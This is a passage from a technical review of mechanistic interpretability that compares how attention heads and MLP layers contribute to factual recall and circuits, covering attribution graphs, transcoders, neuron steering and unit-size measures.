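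All three results are also consistent with early attention supplying the subject's identity, which the MLPs then use to look up facts. Restoring attention's output would put that identity back into the residual stream, and the MLPs, which are recomputed, would use it to retrieve the facts. The effect would then be attributed to attention even though it runs through the MLPs, as can happen with heads in path patching. In the freezing test, the restored stream already contains the subject's identity, so freezing attention has little effect, but freezing the MLPs prevents the lookup. Setting attention to zero would remove the input the MLPs need for the lookup.

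A similar conflict had already appeared in GPT-J. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a strong effect of early attention at the subject's last token, but little loss when attention is frozen. It suggests that attention there joins the pieces of a name that spans several tokens. Choe and colleagues tested this idea on one-token subjects, and the Qwen pattern remained, so joining names cannot be the whole explanation. A head can also attend to the subject's own token and pass on its identity. A more direct test would restore early attention while holding that token's MLPs at their corrupted values.

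The difference also does not exactly match model families. In Llama 3.2 3B, setting early attention to zero did more damage than removing early MLPs, while the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen depended on both. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none explained the pattern. There is fairly good evidence that early attention matters more in some models, but only weak evidence that it stores their facts.

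### What do head-level circuits add?

Studies of single heads describe in more detail the second stage, in which the last token collects the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) sorts heads by what they attend to. Subject heads attend to the subject and extract facts about it, sometimes irrelevant ones. Relation heads attend to the words for the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, without favoring the right one. Mixed heads do both. For a prompt about the sport an athlete plays, a relation head might raise the scores of several sports, and a subject head might raise those of the athlete's sport and team. The right sport wins because both heads raise its score. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) uses much the same categories but calls them mover, relation and mixture heads.

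Yao, Zhang and colleagues looked for full circuits with heads and whole MLP layers as nodes in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024). They mainly used GPT-2 medium and the ACDC algorithm. Circuits with under 10% of the edges put the right answer among the top ten tokens for 73% of the examples used to build them, compared with 98% for the full model. On new examples, the circuits scored 47% and the model 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

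For capital cities, the circuit had 451 edges and scored 100% on the examples used to build it. It scored zero on the new examples, but the full model did too, so this test cannot show whether the circuit represents a general way of recalling capitals.

The main example is "The official language of France is". Head 13 of layer 14 attends to the relation and raises the scores of words such as "language". Head 7 of the same layer, a mover head, brings information from "France" to the last token. Both heads feed into MLP 17, after which "French" becomes the model's top prediction, and later heads strengthen that prediction.

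Yao, Zhang and colleagues found that the mover head's output already contained "French", while the probability of "France" at the last token stayed near zero. They therefore disagree, in this case, with earlier researchers, who had proposed that such a head carries "France" to the last token, where an MLP converts it into "French". They think the head extracts the answer and the MLP combines it with other information to make it the top prediction. But they describe MLP 17 only as a whole layer, and do not show which of its neurons raise "French", or whether those neurons respond to the country, the relation or both.

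The same study shows why two-step questions are harder to interpret. The model can name the capital of "the home country of Thierry Mugler", a French fashion designer, but it gives the same answer when the words about the home country are missing. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model first identified France and then recalled its capital.

### From Dallas to Austin in transcoder features

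In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing intermediate step when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They traced how the model reached this answer with an attribution graph, which they built using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group they call "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then both support features that promote "Austin". They also found a shortcut to the answer, so the model apparently does not rely on two-step reasoning alone.

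Interventions on the original model supported the main path. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give an answer that was not a capital. The most convincing test replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced the matching capital.

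Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects, which makes the agreement more meaningful. But they also chose which cases to publish, and they say their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example shows that a model can use an intermediate state, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Do the same steps appear in single neurons?

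Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without training a transcoder. They used RelP, the gradient-based method from their work on verb agreement, to score each MLP neuron's contribution to the five highest logits. Before building the circuit, they excluded 12 neurons by hand. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, picked 23 neurons that seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

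| Group | Neurons | Layers (0–31) | Examples of what the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | Phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups match those of Lindsey and colleagues, even though the model and the units differ. Arora and colleagues tested the groups by steering, which meant multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

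The match is less independent than it looks, because Arora and colleagues already knew the earlier study's categories when they chose their neurons. They chose only 23 of the circuit's 257 neurons (9%), and a person who expects a group for Texas has a good chance of finding one among 257 descriptions. Some of the labels also fit loosely, since a neuron for words ending in "un" is not specific to Austin. Steering shows that the selected neurons can affect the answer as expected, but not that they account for most of the computation. A useful control would be to steer random groups of the other 234 neurons just as strongly and measure how often the answer changes.

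Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron on more cases, using 50 questions about different cities. Neuron 8079 in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the questions.

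Their choice of output measure helped them find this neuron. The total of the top five logits credits neurons that promote any capital. A logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento", with Oakland in the corrupted prompt, would have given such a neuron little or no credit, because both prompts ask for a capital. Part of the agreement between the feature and neuron accounts therefore comes from asking both models the same question.

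*ADAG* (2026), from the same group, addresses the manual selection by using language models to describe groups of neurons automatically, and repeats the analysis of state capitals in Qwen3 32B. *ACE* (2025) also describes multi-step recall in terms of neurons, in GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. In its account, "query" neurons represent either an intermediate subject, such as the state in the Dallas question, or part of the answer, and they activate "value" neurons with recognizable meanings. These results make it harder to argue that Qwen models recall facts through attention alone.

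### Do the finer results take work away from the heads?

The neuron-level findings mostly fill in steps missing from the head-level account. A relation head can bring to the last token the information that the question asks for a capital, but a circuit of heads and whole MLP layers does not show what happens to that information there. A plausible next step is that the "say a capital" neurons use it. Similarly, a single neuron in Gemma 2B turns a head's signal about the subject into a choice of verb form. The neuron groups for Texas identify an intermediate result that a node labeled "MLP, layer 6" would hide.

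The accounts may still conflict over the final step. In the head-level circuit for "French", the mover head extracts the answer before the MLP acts. In the Dallas graph, MLP features seem to combine "Texas" with "capital" to produce "Austin". Steering neuron 8079 at first seems to favor the MLPs, since the model outputs "Texas" instead, as if it could no longer convert a state into its capital. Arora and colleagues take the result as evidence that the model performs this conversion internally.

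But the same change could occur even if heads had already extracted "Austin". In the invented example below, heads bring both "Texas" and "Austin" to the last token, and the neurons only favor capitals in general.

| Source | Austin | Texas | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about Dallas, brought by heads | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| "Say a capital" neurons | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The model answers "Austin" because the two sources add up. Without the neurons, "Texas" scores higher, 5 to 4, even though no neuron converted Texas into Austin. *Summing Up the Facts* describes this kind of addition for heads.

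Steering alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could instead check whether what each head writes at the last token already favors "Austin" over other state capitals. The "say Austin" neurons are in the last two of Llama's 32 layers, so they may only strengthen an answer that earlier parts supplied. The published graphs cannot show whether they did, because neither Ameisen and colleagues' method, which Lindsey and colleagues used, nor Arora and colleagues' method has nodes for attention. If a head recalled the capital, both kinds of graph would show its work only as a connection between MLP units.

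## Do neuron and transcoder graphs understate attention instead?

The graphs for the Dallas question have no attention nodes because of how researchers build them. They split each MLP layer into many small units, which addresses the main weakness of component-level circuits. But they also hold every attention pattern fixed so that they can easily calculate one unit's effect on another. Fixing the patterns could make attention look less important than it is.

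### How do researchers build an attribution graph?

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph for one prompt and its next token in five steps:

1. Train transcoders for all the MLP layers on a large body of text.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Record each head's attention pattern and the number by which each normalization layer divides the residual stream.
3. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs. At every layer and token position, add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoders' version of it. This difference is a constant called an error node.
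4. Hold the recorded attention patterns and divisors fixed. On this prompt, the rebuilt model now gives exactly the same output as the original, and the input to each feature is a weighted sum of earlier nodes.
5. Calculate how much each node contributes directly to each later one, then remove the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the explained behavior.

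The finished graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the features, the errors and the possible next tokens. Every node between the prompt and the output therefore represents part of an MLP layer, and attention appears only in the edges.

An edge between two token positions must pass through at least one head. If it passes through exactly one, its size is

a × α × c,

where a is the activation of the earlier feature, α is the weight with which the head attends to that position, and c is a constant that depends on the two features and the head's value and output matrices. Suppose a is 5, α is 0.8 and c is 0.5, so the edge is 2.0. Suppose also that the head would have attended with a weight of only 0.1 if a third feature had been inactive. The edge would then have been 0.25, so the third feature is responsible for 1.75 of the 2 points. The graph gives it no credit for them, because α counts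 as a constant.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their graphs show the information that passes between positions, but "not why the model moved that information". The graphs also add up the contributions of all heads, so a reader cannot tell which heads an edge depends on. The intervention experiments do not provide this missing information, because they also keep the attention patterns from the original run.

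Neuron graphs built with RelP have the same limitation because RelP also treats attention weights as constants. The practice has continued in larger studies. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built transcoder graphs for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The effects in these graphs are exact only if one ignores changes to attention patterns and normalization.

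### What does the graph miss when attention is the main step?

When asked in a multiple-choice question whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer correctly. Ameisen and colleagues' graph traces the answer "B" to that letter in the prompt and to a feature that fires on the tokens after it. The graph doesn't explain how the model recognized 1945 as the right year, because that information acts by changing where heads attend. Lieberum and colleagues' study of Chinchilla, which used the same kind of question, explained the heads but not the MLPs.

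The graphs also miss the main step in a much simpler behavior. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the output but does not show that the model attends to that token because it followed "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had already explained this kind of copying with induction heads, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could seem "a kind of regression" here.

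A word that acts mainly through attention can seem unimportant in these graphs. When a small 18-layer test model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the graph shows very little influence from "National" on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects the attention patterns.

They chose case studies in which attention patterns were not central to the computation, and they report many other prompts on which the limit made their graphs "essentially useless". Their published examples therefore probably overstate how much of a typical behavior MLP features can explain.

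### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to these failed examples with a method for explaining attention patterns. A head's attention weights come from scores, one for each pair of positions. Let x be the residual stream at the position that attends and z the stream at the position it might attend to. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the score is

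xᵀMz,

where M combines the head's query and key matrices. If x is a sum of features aᵢuᵢ and z is a sum of features bⱼvⱼ, where a and b are activations and u and v are directions, then multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features:

aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀMvⱼ).

Other terms involve constants and the parts of the stream that the features do not capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which features made the head attend. Ge and colleagues had already used this decomposition on indirect object identification. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention scores in a similar way, but each term corresponds to a pair of parts of the weight matrices.

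Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge between distant layers can pass through many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The disadvantage is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, as they were with transcoders, so an edge may hold only for the particular prompt.

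On the World War II question, a small set of heads carries the information about option B. These heads tend to attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the feature at option B and adding it to one of the wrong options, and the results supported their explanation. They could not determine how the model computes the "correct answer" feature, because error nodes obscured the inputs it receives from other positions.

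In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attend to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", only in their effect on the attention scores of selected heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts. To get this result, they had to change between 3% and 10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the others. Without the freezing, other heads apparently compensated, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

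The results on yes-or-no questions matter most for judging how much attention and MLPs each contribute. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from the word "banana". The answers differ because of which attention heads attend to "banana", not because of the banana features. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads attend to the word when the color fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the color does not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that feed these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

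The same heads seem to check sums such as "18+5=23", and the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first worked out the color or the sum. Attention itself seems to make the comparison here. A graph with fixed attention patterns and no separate heads would show "banana" contributing to opposite answers without showing why. The researchers call their conclusion preliminary, but it is a reason to doubt that attention only moves information and MLPs do all the computing.

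The method takes a lot of computation. With 100 active features at each of two positions, there are 10,000 feature pairs to consider for a single head. The method is also incomplete because it explains attention scores but not attention weights, which depend on how each score compares with those of competing positions. Researchers still have to look for the important competitors by hand. In 2026, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still described the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. It proposes splitting the space of queries and keys directly into a few interpretable components.

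### Giving attention its own nodes

Another fix is to add attention units to the graph. One way is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention layer, as Kissane and colleagues did in 2024, and use its features as nodes. Each feature's activation is a sum of contributions from each head and each earlier position, so a researcher can see where the information came from. The researcher still has to analyze the attention scores to learn why the heads attended there.

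*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that heads are imperfect units too. It cites Kissane and colleagues, who found features to which several heads contributed, and a study that failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2. It proposes that one head can do several unrelated jobs and several heads can share one job, much as features can be spread over neurons.

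Their replacement for an attention layer, called Lorsa, uses heads that each write along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces the 32 heads of each layer with about 32,000, of which at most 128 are active per token. Groups of 128 heads share query and key matrices, so each replacement layer has only 256 independent sets of these matrices. Lorsa therefore divides what attention writes much more finely than how attention selects which tokens to read from. Each replacement layer has eight times as many weights as the original.

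About a quarter of the learned heads do work that the original model spreads over several heads. For example, one learned head copies the word "you" when it occurred earlier in a similar context, and two heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M share that job almost equally. The learned heads are also about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons of automatic interpretability scores on Pythia-160M, they did better in six, worse in three and about the same in 15.

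Lorsa also shows in more detail how attention retrieves numbers for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three learned heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and one to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three more heads identify the second number in the same way. So each of the few heads that earlier studies found to copy a number may combine several simpler signals.

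In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried a related design, multitoken transcoders, which they described in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Each transcoder feature has its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues considered using these transcoders, or SAEs on attention outputs, but found that errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

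Lorsa's developers have since combined it with transcoders in what they call complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users build such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with separate nodes for attention units and MLP features. Selecting an attention node shows the features that most affected where it attended. These graphs let readers examine both kinds of layer together, but they depend on approximations of attention as well as of the MLPs.

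### Training the model to use less attention

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model instead of the graph. In each attention head, they added a gate to every possible connection between two tokens, which could shut that connection off completely. They then trained existing models further, penalizing the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

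They then built ten attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and measured how much of each edge passed through each head and each key-query pair (one position attending to another in one head). Accounting for 90% of the total took 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the original. Calculating these contributions took minutes per graph instead of hours, because closed connections contribute zero.

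| Example in GPT-2 | Heads needed, original model | Heads needed, sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence of letters (90% of the behavior) | 61 | 9 |
| From "large" to "small" in "The opposite of 'large' is" (80% of the edges) | More than 40 | 5 |

In the second example, the original model's graph connects features for "large" directly to the output "small", but this single edge combines the work of more than 40 heads. In the sparse model, features for "opposite" and "large" affect the keys of the five heads, while features for bracketed tokens mainly affect their queries. Kamath and colleagues studied a similar French prompt in Haiku and found that "opposite" features acted on the queries instead. In both models, the heads turn a word into its opposite rather than just copying it.

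The sparse model differs from the original, so finding that five heads do a job after the extra training does not show that the same five were the important ones among the original 40, or that the original used the same method. The technique is more useful for someone who can choose which model to deploy than for someone who has to explain an existing one.

### What do error nodes hide?

The attention patterns in a standard attribution graph are exact but unexplained, whereas transcoders only approximate the MLPs. Researchers measure the reconstruction error as the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output, divided by the variance of the real output. A value of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means the transcoder does no better than always giving the average output.

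Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer test model had ten million features and an error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features left an error of 21.7%. Small errors can add up across layers. When the researchers used the transcoder in the 18-layer model without correcting its errors, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. All the test prompts were ones the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

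Adding the error nodes restores the original output but does not explain it. An error node has no incoming edges, so a researcher cannot trace anything back through it. In one example, Haiku refuses a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, and the graph cannot show what led to the refusal. Like a whole-layer MLP node, an error node gives the total effect of many neurons without showing what any of them does.

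The effect of errors on a whole graph depends on how many steps they interrupt. Suppose a path has three steps, and at each step 80% of the input comes from known nodes and 20% from an error node. Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score averages over the steps, so it would be 0.80. Their replacement score counts only influence that goes all the way back to the prompt, so it would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. In one of their examples, a graph with cross-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph with a separate transcoder for each layer had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

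Lower reconstruction error does not always make a better graph. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a multi-laboratory review led by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, tested transcoders with an extra linear connection from input to output. The connection reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score. The review also reports that error nodes are often too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

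### Are many transcoder features just neurons?

Transcoders introduce errors, so they are worth using only if their features are better units than the neurons they replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with one to 27 billion parameters. They looked for "neuron features", which are transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely match those of one MLP neuron. Their usual threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They counted each neuron as two units because neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations.

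Neuron features are rare in early layers but common in later ones. In the late layers of Gemma 3, they make up 5.9% of features in the one-billion-parameter model and 37.1% in the largest. They are active much more often than other features, so they account for 57.9% to 82.8% of feature activations in those layers. In attribution graphs, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder except one, where they make up about 38%.

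Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLPs with their most active neurons, about 50 per layer and token. This worked badly at first, with a reconstruction error above 1. After they trained a linear map to correct each layer's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's (by KL divergence) than with transcoders, but the reconstruction error was still much higher. They conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behavior.

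This comparison favors the neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, while transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct activations. A fairer test would train both kinds of unit to reduce KL divergence. In the 2025 review, giving a GPT-2 transcoder this extra training reduced the divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 with almost no change in reconstruction error. It also lowered the replacement score slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so a model with better predictions can give a less complete graph.

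A second test compared how MLP layers and their transcoders respond to small changes in input. In one layer of the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the responses matched with a score of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder features that resemble neurons scored equally well on their own, while the other features scored only about 0.05. By this measure, almost all of the transcoder's match to the layer's local behavior comes from the neuron-like features.

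Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. If a feature reflects something real in the model, both transcoders in a pair should learn it.

| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

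Only about 2% of the largest transcoder's features appeared in both runs, but over half of those were not neuron features, so large transcoders reliably find some structure that single neurons do not show.

The learned features are better at representing specific combinations of words. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching feature fired most strongly on the phrase itself, compared with almost none of the phrases for neurons. Neurons also respond to more unrelated things when they are moderately active than when they are most active. In an example about the color red, transcoder features separated the relevant meaning from the other meanings that three neurons respond to. Transcoders therefore seem to add most in early layers and for narrow concepts.

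These results make the agreement between neuron and transcoder accounts less surprising. If many late features are nearly copies of neurons, researchers who use the two methods are often looking at the same units. This applies less clearly to the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which use cross-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined only two cross-layer transcoders, and found that features that write more to later layers resemble single neurons less.

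### Are the two slants symmetrical?

Component-level graphs describe attention layers better than MLP layers, and attribution graphs do the reverse. In a component-level graph, each MLP layer is a node that automated searches usually select, but the graph doesn't describe what the layer does. A standard attribution graph doesn't describe what attention heads do, and because heads aren't nodes in it, a search can't select them. A feature whose only effect is to direct attention gets no credit.

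The missing attention is also harder to notice. A large MLP node or error node shows that something remains unexplained, but when attention patterns are fixed, nothing in the graph shows that their explanation is missing. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph with every neuron as a node has a perfect replacement score of 1.0. It would have this score even for the World War II question, although nothing in it would explain why the model attended to option B.

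Standard attribution graphs understate attention because researchers hold the attention patterns fixed to make the effects linear, not because the MLP nodes are smaller. Researchers could fix the patterns in a graph with whole-layer MLP nodes too. They can also split the MLPs without leaving attention out, as Yao and colleagues did for verb agreement with a circuit of one head and 18 neurons. How much a standard attribution graph understates attention depends on the prompt. It may miss little when the model mainly combines information that heads have already moved, as in addition, but it can miss the central step when the model has to find the right option in a list.

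## How can attention and MLPs be compared on equal terms?

Researchers can compare attention and MLPs fairly by using the same kind of unit for both, correcting for differences in unit size, or using learned units that do not follow the boundaries of heads and neurons. In each case, they also need ablations and random controls that treat both kinds of layer alike.

### Units of the same kind

The closest counterpart to an MLP neuron inside an attention head is a value channel. Each head in GPT-2 small averages value vectors to produce 64 numbers, one per channel, and each number scales a fixed column of the output matrix, just as a neuron's activation does. A value channel has 768 weights for reading from the residual stream and 768 for writing to it, the same as a neuron. The head's query and key matrices also divide into 64 query-key pairs with 1,536 weights each. GPT-2 small therefore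 has 18,432 attention units (half value channels, half query-key pairs) and 36,864 MLP neurons, all with the same number of weights.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, which comes close to this division. Its "neuron" is one channel of a head in attention and, by default, one entry of the layer's output in an MLP. It uses the MLP's output because this keeps both kinds of layer "on the same d_model footing" (d_model is the width of the residual stream) and takes less computation. GPT-2 small then has 9,216 attention units and 9,216 MLP units.

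The equal count is misleading because an attention channel comes before its layer's output matrix, while an MLP output entry comes after its layer's output matrix. The default setting can make an MLP circuit look more spread out than it is, as output entries did for verb agreement. The toolkit's optional setting for hidden neurons makes the two units comparable.

Even then, the units differ because no nonlinearity acts on a head's 64 value channels one at a time. Like the entries of an MLP layer's output, these channels are therefore not a privileged basis, so a single channel in an ordinary model may be a poor unit even though it has the right size.

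Another option is to keep attention heads whole and split only the MLPs, into single hidden neurons. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach on three models that accept both images and text, with a separate node for each head and neuron at each token position. It compares the circuits for the same task in the two formats, such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a list.

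When each neuron is a separate node, a graph has so many more neurons than heads that a simple count of shared nodes would barely reflect attention. Suppose two circuits each have 50 heads and 2,000 neurons, and they share all the heads but none of the neurons. They then share 50 of their 4,050 distinct nodes, or 1.2%. Nikankin and colleagues instead computed the overlap separately for heads and neurons and averaged the two, which gives 50% in this example. They then corrected for the overlap of random circuits of the same size. The corrected overlap between formats was 12% at the tokens of the question and 38% at the last token.

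Measuring overlap separately for attention and MLPs solves the counting problem, but a head can still outrank single neurons simply because it is much larger.

### Correcting for size

A benchmark that compares circuits at several levels of detail needs a common measure of size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. If the circuit keeps only some of the node's entries, each edge counts in proportion to the share kept, so keeping one of 768 entries counts as 1/768 of the node's edges. *MIB* measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and computes the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so a smaller area is better.

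By this measure, searches for nodes do much worse than searches for edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 0.03 when it ranked edges and 0.27 when it ranked nodes, while random circuits scored 0.75. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor results for nodes to the many edges that come with each node, so the gap partly reflects how the benchmark measures circuit size.

The measure corrects for splitting a node into entries, but not for the difference between a head and a whole MLP layer. In the usual graph of GPT-2 small, a head in the sixth layer has 224 outgoing edges and the MLP in the same layer has 223. The benchmark would count them as almost equal in size, although the MLP has 24 times as many weights.

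Haider and colleagues' circuit for the greater-than task shows how much the choice of measure matters. It has nine attention heads and 3,366 neurons in six MLP layers. The table gives six measures of this circuit, with each head counted in full. The weighted edges extend the benchmark's rule to hidden neurons.

| Measure | Attention | MLPs | MLP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing edges, weighted by the share of neurons kept | 2,053 | 221 | 10% |
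| Outgoing edges, MLP layers whole | 2,053 | 1,005 | 33% |
| Nodes, MLP layers whole | 9 | 6 | 40% |
| Weights, kept neurons only | 1.8 million | 5.2 million | 75% |
| Weights, MLP layers whole | 1.8 million | 28.3 million | 94% |
| Nodes, heads and single neurons | 9 | 3,366 | 99.7% |

MLPs make up anywhere from 10% to almost 100% of the same circuit. None of these figures measures how much attention or MLP layers contribute to comparing years.

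Rankings change in the same way. Suppose an MLP layer in GPT-2 small scores 3.0, a head scores 2.5, and 20 neurons in the MLP layer score 0.1 each. The layer ranks first if the researcher treats it as one node, but the head ranks first if the researcher splits the layer into neurons. Per million weights, the 20 neurons score about 65, the head about 13 and the whole layer about 0.6, which puts the neurons first and the layer last. Dividing by size lowers the layer's score because of its 3,052 other neurons, which may have nothing to do with the task, so no formula for size can replace finding out which neurons matter.

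### Units that can cover parts of either layer

A more thorough solution divides the weight matrices, using the same procedure for attention and MLPs. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They applied this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, retrained the nonzero entries to repair the accumulated errors, and found working circuits for four tasks, including IOI and greater-than.

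With units of this kind, researchers can also attribute a head's attention to individual units, which they cannot do with standard attribution graphs. In one head of layer 9, removing a single query unit changed an attention weight by as much as 0.775. But Yan and colleagues compare circuits by their total number of units and connections, so their main results do not show how much of each circuit is in attention and how much is in MLPs.

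*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the company Goodfire, also splits matrices into simple parts, but trains the parts so that few are necessary on any input. It finds about 10,000 active parts in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each token. Most attention parts span several heads. In the model's second layer, 386 of the 848 active parts (46%) belong to attention, although attention has a third of that layer's weights.

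In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so each neuron or attention channel had only a few connections. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss. Having few connections also gives individual attention channels a meaning they need not have in an ordinary model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually.

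The next table counts the parts in the small circuits that both groups described. It leaves out residual stream channels because they belong to neither attention nor MLP layers.

| Model | Behavior | Attention parts | MLP parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Predict "her" after "The princess lost" | 2 | 4 |
| Goodfire | Close an angle bracket (11 of 14 parts named) | 3 | 8 |
| OpenAI | Close a string with the matching quotation mark | 2 | 2 |
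| OpenAI | Close a nested list | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Recall whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 | 0 |

These counts are not evidence of a general bias in either direction. The three OpenAI tasks require information from earlier in the code, which only attention can bring forward. Gao and colleagues chose these tasks because they seemed simple. In the most complete circuit, which handles quotation marks, one MLP neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

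In the nested-list circuit, attention does some of the computing. One head estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A later head uses this estimate as its query and responds only if the depth is high enough, so its attention weights act as a threshold. This explanation correctly predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. But it leaves out 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels, which bring the circuit's total to 48 MLP parts and 13 attention parts. Even when attention and MLPs are counted in equal units, a simplified description can make a circuit look like the work of attention alone.

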